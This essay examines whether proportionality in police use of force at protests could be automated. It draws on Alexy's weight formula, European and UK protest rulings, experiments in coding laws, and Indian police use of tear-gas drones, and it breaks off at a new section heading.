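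The formula is more useful for checking a decision than for making one. Alexy showed this with a German ruling that upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The Federal Constitutional Court had accepted that the evidence for the ban was uncertain but "maintainable", which makes *R*₂ equal to 1/2. The aim can score at most 4, so the denominator is at most 2 when the abstract weights are equal. To uphold the ban, the court must therefore have regarded the interference with liberty as moderate at most. It had not said so, but readers can now ask whether that grade was right. A police force could record its grades for each dispersal so that outsiders can check them too.

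### What the critics say

One old objection to balancing is that the competing interests have no common measure. Alexy's main example against this objection is the case of *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The Federal Constitutional Court graded the damages as a serious interference with free expression. It held that the first insult, one of a series of joke names, did moderate harm at most, so damages for it were disproportionate. The second was humiliating and did serious harm, so damages for it could stand. Alexy's formula treats the second insult as a tie, because the interference and the harm were both serious, and it allows the state's interference when there is a tie.

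Alexy argued that judges can compare an insult with a sum of money by asking how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution. People who argue about that already assume a shared point of view, so judges need only a rough scale to grade each one. This seems a good answer to the claim that comparison is impossible, but it gives less support to the idea that a comparison has one right result. Alexy conceded that people could dispute the grade for "born Murderer".

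The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the related objection that, without rational standards, weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively", according to custom. Alexy answered that the court had given reasons, for instance that damages might make the magazine less willing to publish in the same way in future. Arguments, he wrote, are "the public expression of reflection". That defence helps judges, but it is a problem for automation. On Alexy's account, grading is rational because someone argues for the grade and other people can argue back. A device that returned a 4 for tear gas without giving reasons would be open to Habermas's objection.

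The charge of false precision concerns the arithmetic itself. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, an article on value conflicts in constitutional law, points out that multiplying and dividing make sense only on a ratio scale, on which one thing can be worth twice as much as another. The article expresses doubt that anyone can establish such a scale for constitutional values. A ranking is easier to defend, but it shows only that a serious interference is worse than a moderate one, not by how much.

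A ranking is enough when the abstract weights are equal and all the facts are certain, because serious then outweighs moderate whatever numbers stand for them. When the facts are uncertain, the result can depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose the police on the bridge want to lift the protesters out of the road, a moderate interference, because it is plausible but not certain that an ambulance cannot pass. With grades of 1, 2 and 4, *W* is 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, which is a tie. If "serious" counts as 3 instead, *W* is about 1.33 and the police must leave the protesters where they are. If it counts as 5, *W* is 0.8 and the police may lift them. All three scales rank the grades in the same order, and the law does not specify which is correct.

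Alexy wrote that legal scales are crude and that the numbers only illustrate a structure whose real premises are judgements about degree. He allowed up to nine grades, from very light to very serious, because nobody could justify a finer grade such as "seriously slightly moderate". *Una vez más*, a Spanish-language article on the formula, similarly reports wide agreement on the two laws of balancing but criticises their mathematical expression. Treating the numbers as only an illustration rescues the theory but gives up the calculation, so the police cannot use the numbers to work out whether to lift anybody.

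Habermas's deeper complaint was that balancing turns rights into interests like any other. Once every reason can count as a reason of policy, he wrote, a "fire wall" collapses. Alexy replied that rights become harder and harder to override as the interference grows, and he showed this with a nine-grade scale on which each grade is worth double the one before. His example is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, where the prisoner's freedom outweighs the case for punishment by 256 to 1. If the grades were numbered 1 to 9 and subtracted instead of divided, the difference would be only 8.

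Even so, making grave interferences very hard to justify is different from prohibiting them. Alexy wrote that reasons can "scarcely ever" justify the gravest interferences, whereas the ban on cruel treatment in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exceptions. A programmer would have to enter that ban as a constraint, like the duty to protect a lawful speaker, rather than as a very high value of *I*₁.

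Objections to Alexy's formula do not automatically count against proportionality as courts practise it. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory only partly describes the German court's work, and fits especially badly when the court strikes down a statute. According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, the jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde objected in the 1990s to the practice itself, holding that judges who review statutes for proportionality take over a role that belongs to the democratic process. Cases about obstructive protests have raised questions of both how courts weigh interests without a formula and whether a legislature may do the weighing for them.

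### Two roadblocks, judged on their facts

In May 2003 Lithuanian farmers protested against falling prices for their produce. Local authorities had given them permits to gather near three highways, and for two days they did so without trouble. Their talks with the government had stalled by about noon on 21 May, when they walked onto the roads, roughly 500 people on one, 250 on another and 1,500 on the third. Three men also parked tractors on the carriageway. The blockades lasted about two days and ended when the negotiations succeeded.

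A court convicted five farmers of rioting and, according to a summary by the European Court of Human Rights, gave them suspended sentences of sixty days. For a year they could not leave home for more than a week without permission. They complained to the European Court, where two panels considered the same events and disagreed. The Court's *Kudrevičius and others v. Lithuania* (2015) describes both rulings. The first panel ruled for the farmers by four votes to three. It stressed that nobody had been violent, that the farmers had let some vehicles through, that only one haulage company had sued, and that another farmer, who had blocked traffic with a handcart, was only fined about 12 euros.

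The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that rehears important cases, disagreed and found no violation. It gave more weight to the farmers' decision to leave the permitted sites on purpose, when they had no sudden event to respond to and could have gone to the administrative courts. According to *Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania* in the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid, the blockade still counted as a peaceful assembly, so the state had to justify the convictions. But the blockade received weaker protection because the disruption was deliberate, not a side effect of the protest.

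The Grand Chamber said that the authorities must tolerate some disruption, but that the degree of tolerance required "cannot be defined *in abstracto*". It also doubted that the offence could be defined more exactly, because people can disrupt ordinary life in endless ways and no legislator could be expected to list them all. Even the size of the disruption was disputed. The border guard reported queues of lorries up to ten kilometres long, while the farmers maintained that traffic had flowed "even better than usual".

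The UK Supreme Court considered a much smaller blockade in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ziegler and others* (2021). In September 2017, opponents of the arms trade lay down on one side of an approach road to an arms fair in east London. Parsons recounts in *Examining protestors rights* that they used lock boxes, the police arrested them, and the trial court acquitted them of obstructing the highway because they had a lawful excuse. A higher court overturned the acquittals, but the Supreme Court sided with the protesters by a majority.

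The UK Supreme Court accepted that the right to protest covers deliberate obstruction, and then considered the facts of the case. The protesters were peaceful and caused no disorder. They targeted vehicles heading for the fair, did not block the highway completely, and were there for 90 to 100 minutes.

A machine could measure how long a protest lasts and how much road it blocks, but neither court set a threshold for either. The cases therefore don't determine what should happen to the people on the bridge after six hours, even though that falls between the hundred minutes on half a road, which was lawful, and the forty-eight hours on three highways. The cases also differ in the permits, the target and what the protesters were trying to achieve, and the two Strasbourg panels disagreed about the forty-eight-hour blockade.

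Both cases also concern prosecution after the event. The Lithuanian police had looked for ways around the blockades and urged angry lorry drivers to wait for the talks to finish. In the same judgment, the European Court of Human Rights recalled an earlier Turkish case in which it had found the police's use of pepper spray on a demonstration disproportionate, although the demonstration could have disrupted traffic.

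### When a legislature settles the balance first

In *Ziegler*, two of the judges wrote that proportionality requires a "fact-specific enquiry" into the individual case. Many lawyers took this as a general rule, which would have meant that no legislature could fix the balance for protests in advance. In *Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2022), seven judges of the UK Supreme Court rejected that reading.

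The case concerned a bill to create safe access zones around clinics that provide abortions. Protesters had chased women leaving clinics and pressed plastic baby dolls on them. The bill made it an offence to influence patients, staff or companions inside a zone in connection with their visit, whether on purpose or recklessly. Each zone extended 100 metres from the clinic's entrances, or up to 250 metres if the clinic asked for more. The offence covered quiet prayer as well as shouting, and it had no defence of reasonable excuse. The attorney general argued that the lack of this defence made the offence disproportionate, because no court could consider whether a particular protester deserved to be convicted.

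Lord Reed, writing for all seven judges, held that a general law can itself ensure that it is applied proportionately. He relied on European rulings that allow a state to adopt general measures for "pre-defined situations", even if this leads to some hard cases. Such measures may be better than case-by-case decisions if deciding each case separately would cause uncertainty, delay or arbitrariness. He also cited a Canadian case in which judges thought that characterising every approach to every woman entering a clinic was "too difficult a calculus", and that a clear rule would work better.

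He also relied on an English case, *Cuciurean*, in which a man dug and occupied a tunnel beside a railway to obstruct the building of a new line. The judges held that anyone who meets the definition of aggravated trespass has gone beyond what the right to protest protects. *Ziegler* was different because the highway offence includes a defence of lawful excuse, and both sides had agreed that proportionality applied through that defence.

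The strongest authority on the other side was *Perinçek v Switzerland*, a 2015 judgment in which the European Court said that convicting someone for what he has expressed requires a detailed look at his conduct, and that it is "normally" not enough for a general rule to cover it. Lord Reed answered that "normally" leaves room for exceptions. That word alone is weak support, but he also had stronger arguments. The Swiss law punished an opinion wherever a person expressed it and could lead to prison, while the Northern Irish bill restricted only the place and carried a maximum fine of £500. The UN Human Rights Committee might still have been harder to persuade, because it presumes that blanket restrictions are disproportionate.

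Of the three rulings, this one is the most encouraging for automation. It allows a legislature to turn a standard into a rule for a defined class of cases, so courts need not weigh proportionality again in each one. Software could measure 100 metres from a door. But two things limit how far the ruling supports automation.

One is that a legislature had struck the balance. The Assembly's health committee had received 6,459 written submissions and discussed the bill at twelve meetings, and the full Assembly had debated a defence of reasonable excuse and voted it down. The European Court attaches particular weight to the quality of that kind of review, and a supplier who sets *I*₁ to 2 in a configuration file has done nothing comparable.

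A settled rule may also contain questions that need judgement. Lord Reed expected "factual questions of some delicacy" about whether someone's conduct fitted the bill's wording. A woman standing silently ninety metres from a clinic may be praying for the patients to change their minds or waiting for a lift. He also discussed the offence of disobeying police conditions on an assembly, where a conviction is proportionate because the prosecution must first prove that a senior officer reasonably believed serious disorder or disruption might follow. The legislature settled the balance there only by requiring an officer to assess the situation on the day. A program could check that someone had recorded such a belief, but the record would not prove that the officer reasonably held it.

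The judges said that assessing proportionality means applying a series of legal tests to the facts. Better sensors would give a more accurate account of the facts, but they would not change the tests.

### The person inside the zone

In the reference, the judges decided that a conviction under the bill would not breach a protester's rights to conscience, speech and assembly. They did not decide how much force an officer may use to enforce the zone. The bill let a constable direct someone to leave, or remove her, if he had reasonable grounds to believe that she was committing the offence or about to. It did not specify how much force he could use, and the judges' reasons do not settle the question. They pointed to the small fine and to the protesters' freedom to make the same case almost anywhere else. Neither point does much to justify using a stun device, which has the same effect on the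 body inside the zone as outside it.

A statute that expressly allowed machines to enforce such zones might well survive a challenge brought before it took effect. Under the test Lord Reed applied to such challenges, a law passes if it can operate compatibly with rights in all or almost all cases, and a law that permitted "reasonable force" would probably pass. Each use of force could still be challenged under the force test.

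Suppose the silent woman is praying, means the patients to notice, and refuses to leave. She has committed the offence, and no court needs to ask whether convicting her is proportionate. But the law settles only whether she can be fined, not whether a machine may spray her for ignoring a warning.

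## Experiments in turning legal judgement into code

A speed limit seems like one of the easiest laws to automate, because a driver is either over the limit or not, and the law usually doesn't consider whether she meant to be. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how easy it is in a 2013 paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They gave 52 programmers data from a single drive and asked each of them to write software that would ticket the driver.

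### Fifty-two programs for one drive

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the United States military academy, where three of the four academics taught. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the academics compiled a realistic set of speed limits by hand. The students worked separately and had two weeks.

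One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy and which the academics also explained aloud.

The drive lasted about an hour. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

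Much of the trouble came from the sensor. An officer with a speed gun typically takes a reading and writes a ticket, so she rarely has to decide when one speeding offence ends and the next begins. A programmer working with continuous measurements does have to decide. Suppose a car's sensor takes one reading a second, and in an hour the car exceeds the limit in ten separate stretches totalling 400 seconds. It goes more than 5 mph over in two of those stretches, and never more than 10 mph over.

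| What the program treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 400 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 10 |
| Each stretch that goes more than 5 mph over | 2 |
| Each stretch that goes more than 10 mph over | 0 |

All four programs correctly compare the speed with the limit. If an engineer fits a sensor that takes ten readings a second, the first program issues 4,000 tickets for the same drive.

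The last two rows depend on tolerance, which is also missing from the sign. Ars Technica noted that most police officers let drivers exceed the limit by 5 to 10 mph. Officers had done this for years, although the statute didn't mention it. Some tolerance is reasonable, because the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. In Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the robot ethicist Kate Darling describes the students as choosing between the letter of the law, with a ticket for every violation, and its intent, which tolerates minor ones.

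Programmers given the same task would probably disagree less than the range of results suggests, since the groups had different instructions. The students also had no legal training, and they all worked on one drive. But they could not tell from the letter of the law alone whether a minute of speeding was one offence or sixty. The academics later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

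### What a specification can settle

The academics concluded that code applies the same instructions to everyone, but that programmers put their own biases into them. Those biases can vary widely unless a legislature or police force takes precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. If a specification tells every programmer to treat consecutive readings as one offence and to ignore anything under 5 mph, their programs should agree much more closely.

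Even if the programmers all agreed on 5 mph, it could still be the wrong figure. The specification only moves the choice from them to whoever writes it, and that person is then making law in a small way. Robohub reports that the academics warned against leaving such details to outside contractors, because the details should be set by someone with the authority to make rules. They also suggested a body to set standards for automated enforcement, and wanted the code to stay open to inspection.

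Rule-makers may even want the machine to depart from the written rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes, identifies a deliberate gap between a clear rule and how the technology enforces it. So even when a rule is clear, someone may have to decide separately what the machine will enforce.

An obvious remedy is to pair programmers with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested this with an excerpt from the United States Bankruptcy Code that mixed definite and open-ended requirements. Fifteen teams each built a tool where ordinary users could enter their circumstances and find out how the law applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of work, including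 the teams' screens and conversations.

The tools mostly gave incorrect legal advice, and they made the law look stricter than it is. Adding a legal expert did not prevent this, because the two partners reasoned about the statute differently and had no method for combining their approaches. The participants failed to notice their mistakes, and the computer scientists were especially overconfident in their tools.

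The participants were students working on bankruptcy in an experiment, so the results may not carry over to a police supplier with a year to do the work and practising lawyers to consult. But they do suggest that a supplier's confidence is poor evidence that its software follows the law. The tendency to err on the strict side is also worrying. Overly strict advice might lead someone in debt to give up a claim she could have won, while a crowd-control system with the same tendency would use force on people whom the law protects.

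### From a speed limit to "disperse if necessary"

A speed limit at least supplies a number. An instruction to disperse a crowd "if necessary" doesn't, so the programmer has to find some.

The UN Human Rights Committee's test of whether violence is "manifestly widespread" raises the same counting problem as the Prius experiment. Suppose two men in a march of 300 people fight for a minute while four cameras film them. Software that checks each camera's picture ten times a second could log 2,400 detections of violence. A program that counted detections might classify the violence as widespread, although the other 298 marchers had done nothing. A better program would merge the detections into one fight, but its programmer would still have to decide whether a twenty-second pause makes it two fights, and whether a bottle thrown by an onlooker counts against the march.

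A specification could settle all of that by requiring programmers to count people instead of detections, leave out onlookers, and treat violence as widespread once one marcher in ten has used it in the past five minutes. Fifty-two programmers might well write similar programs from this. But the figure of one in ten is invented, and every machine that used it would treat violence in a march of 300 as widespread once 30 people had thrown something within five minutes. Even if the programmers agreed, no one would have shown that their answer was lawful.

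Necessity is harder still, because it depends on what would have happened if the police had acted differently. The Prius's computer recorded every speed the students needed, but no sensor can record whether a crowd would have gone home if the police had waited another ten minutes. Software could estimate this from earlier protests, but a police force that usually disperses crowds early will have few records of what happens when it waits. A programmer under pressure might write software that checks only whether officers gave two warnings, much as software could accept a token effort to protect a speaker.

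Some of the difficulty comes from ordinary language. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) points out that laws meant for software are often ambiguous or incomplete when lawmakers write them in the usual way. A more exact language would expose the gap in "if necessary" before anyone built the machine, but lawmakers would still have to fill it.

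*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for turning suitable laws into executable code, but accepts that words such as "reasonable" are hard to encode because they are meant to be open-ended. It treats rules for operating machines as suitable and constitutional interpretation as unsuitable. A crowd-control robot would need both kinds of law. "Do not exceed walking pace within two metres of a person" is a rule for operating a machine, and engineers could test whether the robot follows it. Whether the robot may push that person off the road is a question about the person's rights.

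Mistakes are also harder to put right at a protest, because a driver can contest a ticket before paying it but a protester can't appeal against tear gas in time to prevent the harm. In the discussion that Darling reported, the law professor Harry Surden compared automated enforcement with software that removes videos for breach of copyright, and said that appealing should be as easy as removal.

### A final check before force

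Engineers could let other software choose the robot's actions and write the law only into a final check. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed such a check for military robots and called it an ethical governor. It compares each proposed use of force with coded prohibitions and obligations. A simple version would allow force only if it broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it.

Suppose a police force adapted the idea for a robot that fires a restraining net, and the robot's planning software proposes to net a man who has just thrown a bottle. The check might go as follows.

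1. The system assembles its description of the scene. The man threw a glass bottle, he is holding another, and the nearest person is two metres away.
2. It goes through the prohibitions. These might rule out netting a child, a person who is only sitting down, or anyone at the top of a flight of stairs. A single match blocks the net.
3. It looks for an obligation, such as a commander's instruction to stop attacks on people. If no instruction covers this man, the robot does nothing.
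4. It compares the net with milder measures, such as a spoken warning or pointing the man out to officers. It chooses the mildest one that it predicts will work, and rejects the net if the predicted injuries exceed a limit.
5. It fires or holds back, and stores its reasons.

Engineers could test this logic thoroughly because it is short. Most of the legal judgement goes into the description and the predictions, which the check assumes are correct. Someone or something must already have established that this is the man who threw the bottle, that the bottle was glass, and that he means to throw the next one rather than drink from it. The third step assumes that the commander's instruction is lawful. The fourth assumes that the system can predict what a warning would achieve, which raises the problem of necessity again.

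If the decision depends on five facts, and the system has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each, it has about a 77 per cent chance of being right about all five, provided the errors are independent. Some of the mistakes would not change the outcome, but the others would lead the robot to net the wrong person even though it had followed its rules exactly.

The programmer also has to decide what the robot does when its software is uncertain, for example about whether a small figure in a hood is a child. A rule that blocks the net only when the software detects a child will let the robot fire in this case, while a rule that blocks the net until the software has ruled out a child will make it hold back. The second rule is safer for the person in the hood, but it may stop the robot so often that the police ask the supplier to relax it.

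Moving the design from war to policing makes the description harder to produce. The law of war often lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because of the side they belong to, but the test for police force depends on what the person is doing at that moment.

A check like this makes more sense as a limit on a remote-controlled machine. An officer would decide on each use of force, and the software could block shots at head height or at someone on a staircase. Its errors would then mostly prevent force. They could still do harm if the officer was trying to stop an attack, but the software could not start using force on its own.

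### When a protester hits the robot

A robot can also provoke violence by the way it moves. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, examined when United States law lets a person use force against a robot. The person must reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportionate to the threat. A robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so they argued that someone might be justified in destroying it even when the threat was fairly small. They also thought that courts should hold people who fear a robot to a lower standard than people who fear another person, because robots are unfamiliar and hard to read.

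The paper makes recommendations to companies, researchers and standards bodies. Despite its title, it does not turn self-defence law into instructions a robot could follow to choose a path. It recommends that companies announce that a person's safety always comes before the robot's in a physical conflict. It also recommends that researchers look for robot behaviour that people interpret consistently, and find out how attitudes differ between groups, especially those that earlier technologies have harmed. Its recommendation for standards bodies is to specify how robots should behave around bystanders who have never used one.

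The paper's invented scenarios show why a sensible rule may not be enough. In one, a robot follows a person home at night, keeping a constant distance, and then speeds up to pass. In another, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and enters its "safe mode" by sitting down, which alarms the person even more. Copying human manners may not help either. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but another person more when he approached slowly.

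All of this is worse at a protest, where people can't hear a spoken explanation over the chanting and those at the front may have no room to step back. If a robot rolls towards a line of seated marchers and one kicks it over, she may have reasonably feared that it would crush her legs. But because serious damage to property can count as violence, software might log the kick as a reason to disperse the march. The robot would then have helped to produce the evidence for using force. Designers could prevent this by excluding damage to the robot from that calculation.

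It is uncertain how far self-defence would protect her. The paper deals mainly with robots that share public space while doing some other job, and a court might take a different view of someone who resisted a police machine enforcing a lawful order. The paper leaves for later work when a robot may use force to protect a person, but predicts that the legal justification will be much narrower than it is for people defending themselves.

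### Learning from examples

Police could use a model to judge when dispersal is necessary, without anyone having to set a threshold such as one marcher in ten. Engineers might collect footage of past protests, label each clip by whether dispersal was necessary, and train a model to find the pattern. Or they might describe the scene to a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text, and ask whether dispersal is necessary.

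The choices that troubled the West Point students would remain, mostly in how the examples are labelled. If three experienced officers watch a clip and two think dispersal was necessary, the engineer can record the majority view, record the disagreement, or discard the clip. Discarding such clips makes the examples more consistent but removes the hard cases, where guidance is most needed.

Using police decisions as labels would be cheaper but worse, because the model would also copy the unlawful ones. The label for Dearborn would have been "remove the speaker" until the Sixth Circuit ruled, three years later, that the removal was unlawful. Most police decisions at protests never reach an appeal court, so most mistaken labels like this one would go uncorrected.

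A language model, unlike a numerical score, can also give reasons for its answer. These seem to meet Habermas's demand for reasons, but a fluent explanation may not describe what led to the answer. Testers could reuse the neutrality test and change one detail at a time, such as the marchers' race, which should make no difference, or a blocked ambulance, which might. They could also ask separately whether anyone has been violent and whether police should use force, then check that the two answers are compatible. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so testers would need to ask each question many times. A model that recommends dispersal in seven out of ten attempts lacks the consistency that makes code attractive.

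Passing these tests would show that the model was consistent. To check whether its judgements were correct, the testers would need someone to judge the same scenes under the law, and they would need to know how often competent people disagree about those scenes.

### A machine without fear

Human officers make mistakes too, some of them out of fear. In *Bad Cop, No Robot* (Kristian 2020), an opinion article in the magazine Reason, the journalist Bonnie Kristian expected supporters of police robots to argue that a robot would not fear for its life and so would have no reason to shoot in self-defence. Her example was Philando Castile, a motorist whom the police officer Jeronimo Yanez shot during a traffic stop. On this argument, a robot in Yanez's place would not have fired unless someone had programmed it to.

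The argument is strong where only the machine is in danger. An officer who thinks a man is reaching for a gun may die if she waits to be sure, but a robot can wait, because the police lose only the machine if waiting proves to be a mistake. This fits Zhu and colleagues' point about property, since a machine with no right to preserve itself can't rely on self-defence.

The argument that robots will use less force because they feel no fear is weaker in a crowd. When a man raises a bottle in front of a row of people, a robot still has to estimate whether he will throw it, and if it waits, someone else may lose an eye. Much of the force used at protests also has little to do with fear. A woman sitting in the road with her arms linked threatens nobody, and an officer who uses a stun device on her is probably impatient or following an order. A robot programmed to clear the road by a deadline would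 act much as an impatient officer does.

The argument also supports automation less strongly than it seems to, because an officer who controls a robot from a van down the street isn't in danger from the man with the bottle either. If removing fear reduces force, remote control should bring most of the benefit while leaving the decision to a person.

Removing the danger to officers may or may not reduce their use of force. Kristian accepted that officers might escalate less if they were safe, but she thought force would also become easier to use. She compared robots with SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that American police created for sieges, hostage-taking and violent riots. By her account, fewer than one in ten SWAT raids now involve such emergencies. The comparison is not direct evidence about robots, but it is a reasonable warning that police may use equipment beyond its original purpose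 once they have it.

Another argument for machines is that they treat people alike. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, who also wrote the speed-limit paper, accept in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that more consistent decisions can reduce bias and the abuse of discretion. Heyns's concern about officers who use more violence against certain groups gives that argument some weight. But a system that always reacts to the same input in the same way also repeats its mistakes.

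Suppose that officers and a machine each make 1,000 decisions about force and get 20 of them wrong. If the officers' mistakes are independent, they fall on people more or less at random. The machine's mistakes might all fall on people with crutches, because its training footage showed no crutches and it takes a raised one for a weapon. Its error rate is no higher than the officers', but anyone who comes to a march on crutches can expect it to use force on them. If other cities buy the same product, the same thing will happen there.

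Real officers' mistakes aren't fully independent, since officers share training, orders and prejudices. A software fault can also be easier to correct. Once somebody notices the problem with crutches, the supplier can fix every machine with one update, while retraining 1,000 officers takes months and may not work. But somebody has to look for the fault, and the police have to keep records that outsiders can check. An average error rate would hide the fault, so a fair comparison has to break mistakes down by the group of people affected and the severity of their injuries. It should also include officers working at a distance with time to think, since they are the realistic alternative to an autonomous machine.

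Hartzog and colleagues would keep people in the process even if the software performed well. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that when police make one stage more efficient, they should deliberately preserve some inefficiency in another. One main reason is that people can take account of circumstances nobody foresaw, whereas a program's responses must be decided in advance. The other is that societies depend on some lawbreaking, including the civil disobedience of Martin Luther King and Gandhi. A machine that enforced the law perfectly, clearing every unlawful sit-down within a minute, would end that form of protest.

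Automated surveillance makes it harder to keep an officer in the analysis stage because it produces more cases for her to consider. If cameras at a march flag 400 people in an hour and one officer reviews them, she has nine seconds for each. To spend about a minute on each person, the police would need six or seven officers, or software that flagged no more than 60 people an hour for one officer to review.

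## Tear gas dropped by drone on protesters in India

On 15 August 2026, police in the northern Indian city of Chandigarh dropped tear gas on protesters from a drone. The drone was remote-controlled, and a person decided when to release the gas. Using force from a safe distance should have given the police more time to think than an officer facing a thrown bottle would have.

### The march on Chandigarh

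The marchers came from several Sikh organisations led by the Qaumi Insaaf Morcha, a campaign to free Sikh prisoners convicted in connection with militancy in the state of Punjab. According to The Pioneer's *Punjab's Bandi Singhs*, the campaign had kept up a sit-in since January 2023 on the border between the Punjabi city of Mohali and Chandigarh, which the central government administers. On Independence Day its supporters tried to walk from there to the Punjab governor's residence.

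A march in February 2023 had ended with 33 officers injured, according to The Daily Jagran's *Tear Gas, Water Cannons, Stone-Pelting* (2026). This time the police refused permission and put up three layers of barricades. A Hindi report by ETV Bharat (2026) describes barriers welded together and topped with barbed wire. Some protesters tied barricades to tractors and dragged them away. The police used water cannon and then tear gas.

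Hindustan Times reports that around 2 pm a few protesters reached the barricades with swords, and the police sent in the drone carrying gas. They flew two other drones that day, one for surveillance and one for making announcements to the protesters, which the police said also helped them negotiate. The police used about 100 tear gas shells and threw most of them by hand. Stones injured at least eight officers.

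Protesters told The Pioneer that more than a dozen activists were hurt, one with a fracture, and alleged that the police had mixed a chemical into the water cannon, a claim nobody has independently verified. Because so many shells were thrown by hand, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much harm the drone did.

Reports also disagree about who started the violence. The Daily Jagran reports that protesters allegedly threw stones before the police used water cannon and gas. ETV Bharat reports that the stones came after the gas, including the gas from the drone. *Tension at Chandigarh-Mohali border as police stop Sikh groups’ march* (Bajwa, 2026) describes people throwing stones as they resisted the police. It already mentioned both gas and stones when it was last updated, at 1.55 pm. If Hindustan Times has the time of the swords right, people were therefore throwing stones before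 the drone dropped anything, though perhaps not before officers threw the first shell.

Gurcharan Singh, one of the march's leaders, said that it was peaceful, that his side had never broken barricades and that unnecessary barriers had created the tension. Several newspapers reported the tractors, so his claim cannot be true of everyone there. Much of the detail about weapons comes from the police, who had their own reasons to stress the danger. The Tribune's *Simranjit Mann arrested; son among 21 booked* cites police sources as saying that protesters had attacked the barricades with swords, axes and spears.

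### The clamp and the four seconds

These tear gas shells work like hand grenades. Police officials told Hindustan Times that someone pulls the pin before loading the shell, and a clamp on the drone then holds it securely. When the clamp opens, the shell falls and bursts about four seconds later. Each shell weighs around 200 grams and the drone can lift 7 to 8 kilograms, so the drone could carry 35 or more by weight alone, although the number of clamps may set a lower limit.

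The drone's height determines how much of those four seconds the shell spends falling. Ignoring air resistance, a shell dropped from 20 metres lands after about two seconds at roughly 70 kilometres an hour, fast enough to injure anyone it hits. It then lies among people's feet for two more seconds before the gas comes out. If the drone is moving forward at 5 metres a second when the clamp opens, the shell lands about 10 metres beyond the point of release. The operator has to allow for both height and speed to get the gas to a particular place.

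Pushpendra Kumar, the inspector general of police, said that drones place shells more accurately and that officers can turn a drone back if they think civilians may be harmed. He also said that wind can blow gas back at officers who throw shells by hand, which is less of a problem when the drone operator stands elsewhere.

A drone operator can turn back at any point until the clamp opens and the shell falls, an advantage over an officer who has already thrown a shell by hand. Meaningful human control therefore depends on what the operator knows just before release. Hindustan Times describes a safe position with a clear view of the site, but from there an operator might see a group with swords and miss a man behind them who has already been overcome by gas.

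Kumar gave no measurements to support the claim of accuracy. Singh, reporting from the ground for the Hindi news site Jagran, wrote in *कौमी इंसाफ मोर्चा का चंडीगढ़ कूच* that the drone dropped shells near a residential part of Mohali. The shells may still have landed where the operator aimed, since the confrontation took place in a built-up area, but even an accurate drop there could have sent gas towards people's homes.

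### Shambhu and Gaza

Chandigarh's senior superintendent of police, Kanwardeep Kaur, said her force took the idea from the neighbouring state of Haryana. In February 2024 farmers from Punjab set out for Delhi to press demands on the national government, and Haryana's police blocked them at the Shambhu border crossing. Udayavani's *‘Delhi Chalo’: Farmers try to break through road blocks* (2024) reports that police used drones to drop some of their tear gas on 13 February as farmers tried to break the barricades. Protesters threw stones, and smoke filled the area during the stand-off, which lasted hours.

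The equipment came from a unit of the Border Security Force, one of India's paramilitary forces. Deccan Herald reports that it was introduced in 2022 and has a range of 400 to 500 metres. That is much farther than a person can throw a shell, so the drone could drop gas on people well behind the front of a crowd. One injured man told Thred, a news site, that a shell from a drone hit him about half a kilometre from the barrier and knocked him unconscious for a few minutes. This is only one man's account, but if he was that far away, he was almost certainly not pulling at a barricade.

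Tejvir Singh, one of the farmers, told Scroll that he and others at first took the drones for cameras. The noise of the crowd drowned out the propellers, and people did not realise the shells were coming from above until somebody pointed it out. Police who use one drone to give a warning and another to drop gas have to make sure the crowd can tell them apart, because people may otherwise run from the first drone before they hear its warning.

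Some farmers fought back with kites, and The Star's *Kites battle drones as farmers take on police during India protests* (2024) also mentions slingshots and flare guns. Bringing down a drone could be dangerous if it carried the type of clamp that Chandigarh's police described. The shell's pin is already out, so if the crash opened the clamp, the shell would burst wherever it had fallen.

Haryana's drones also crossed the state's legal boundary with Punjab. A senior official in Punjab wrote to his counterpart in Haryana asking him to keep them out, according to Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024). Chandigarh's police drew less attention when their drone dropped gas in Mohali, which is also in Punjab. Software could prevent such crossings fairly easily by comparing a drone's position with a map and stopping it at the border.

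Human Rights Watch (2024) quoted a police official who said his force had identified demonstrators with CCTV and drone cameras and would ask for their passports and visas to be cancelled. That threat might have given even farmers who stayed far from the barricades and the tear gas a reason to stay home the next day.

Israeli forces had used gas-dropping drones earlier, from 2018, against Palestinians protesting near the fence around Gaza. There, as at Shambhu and Chandigarh, people decided when to use force and the drones delivered it.

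### India's law of public tranquillity

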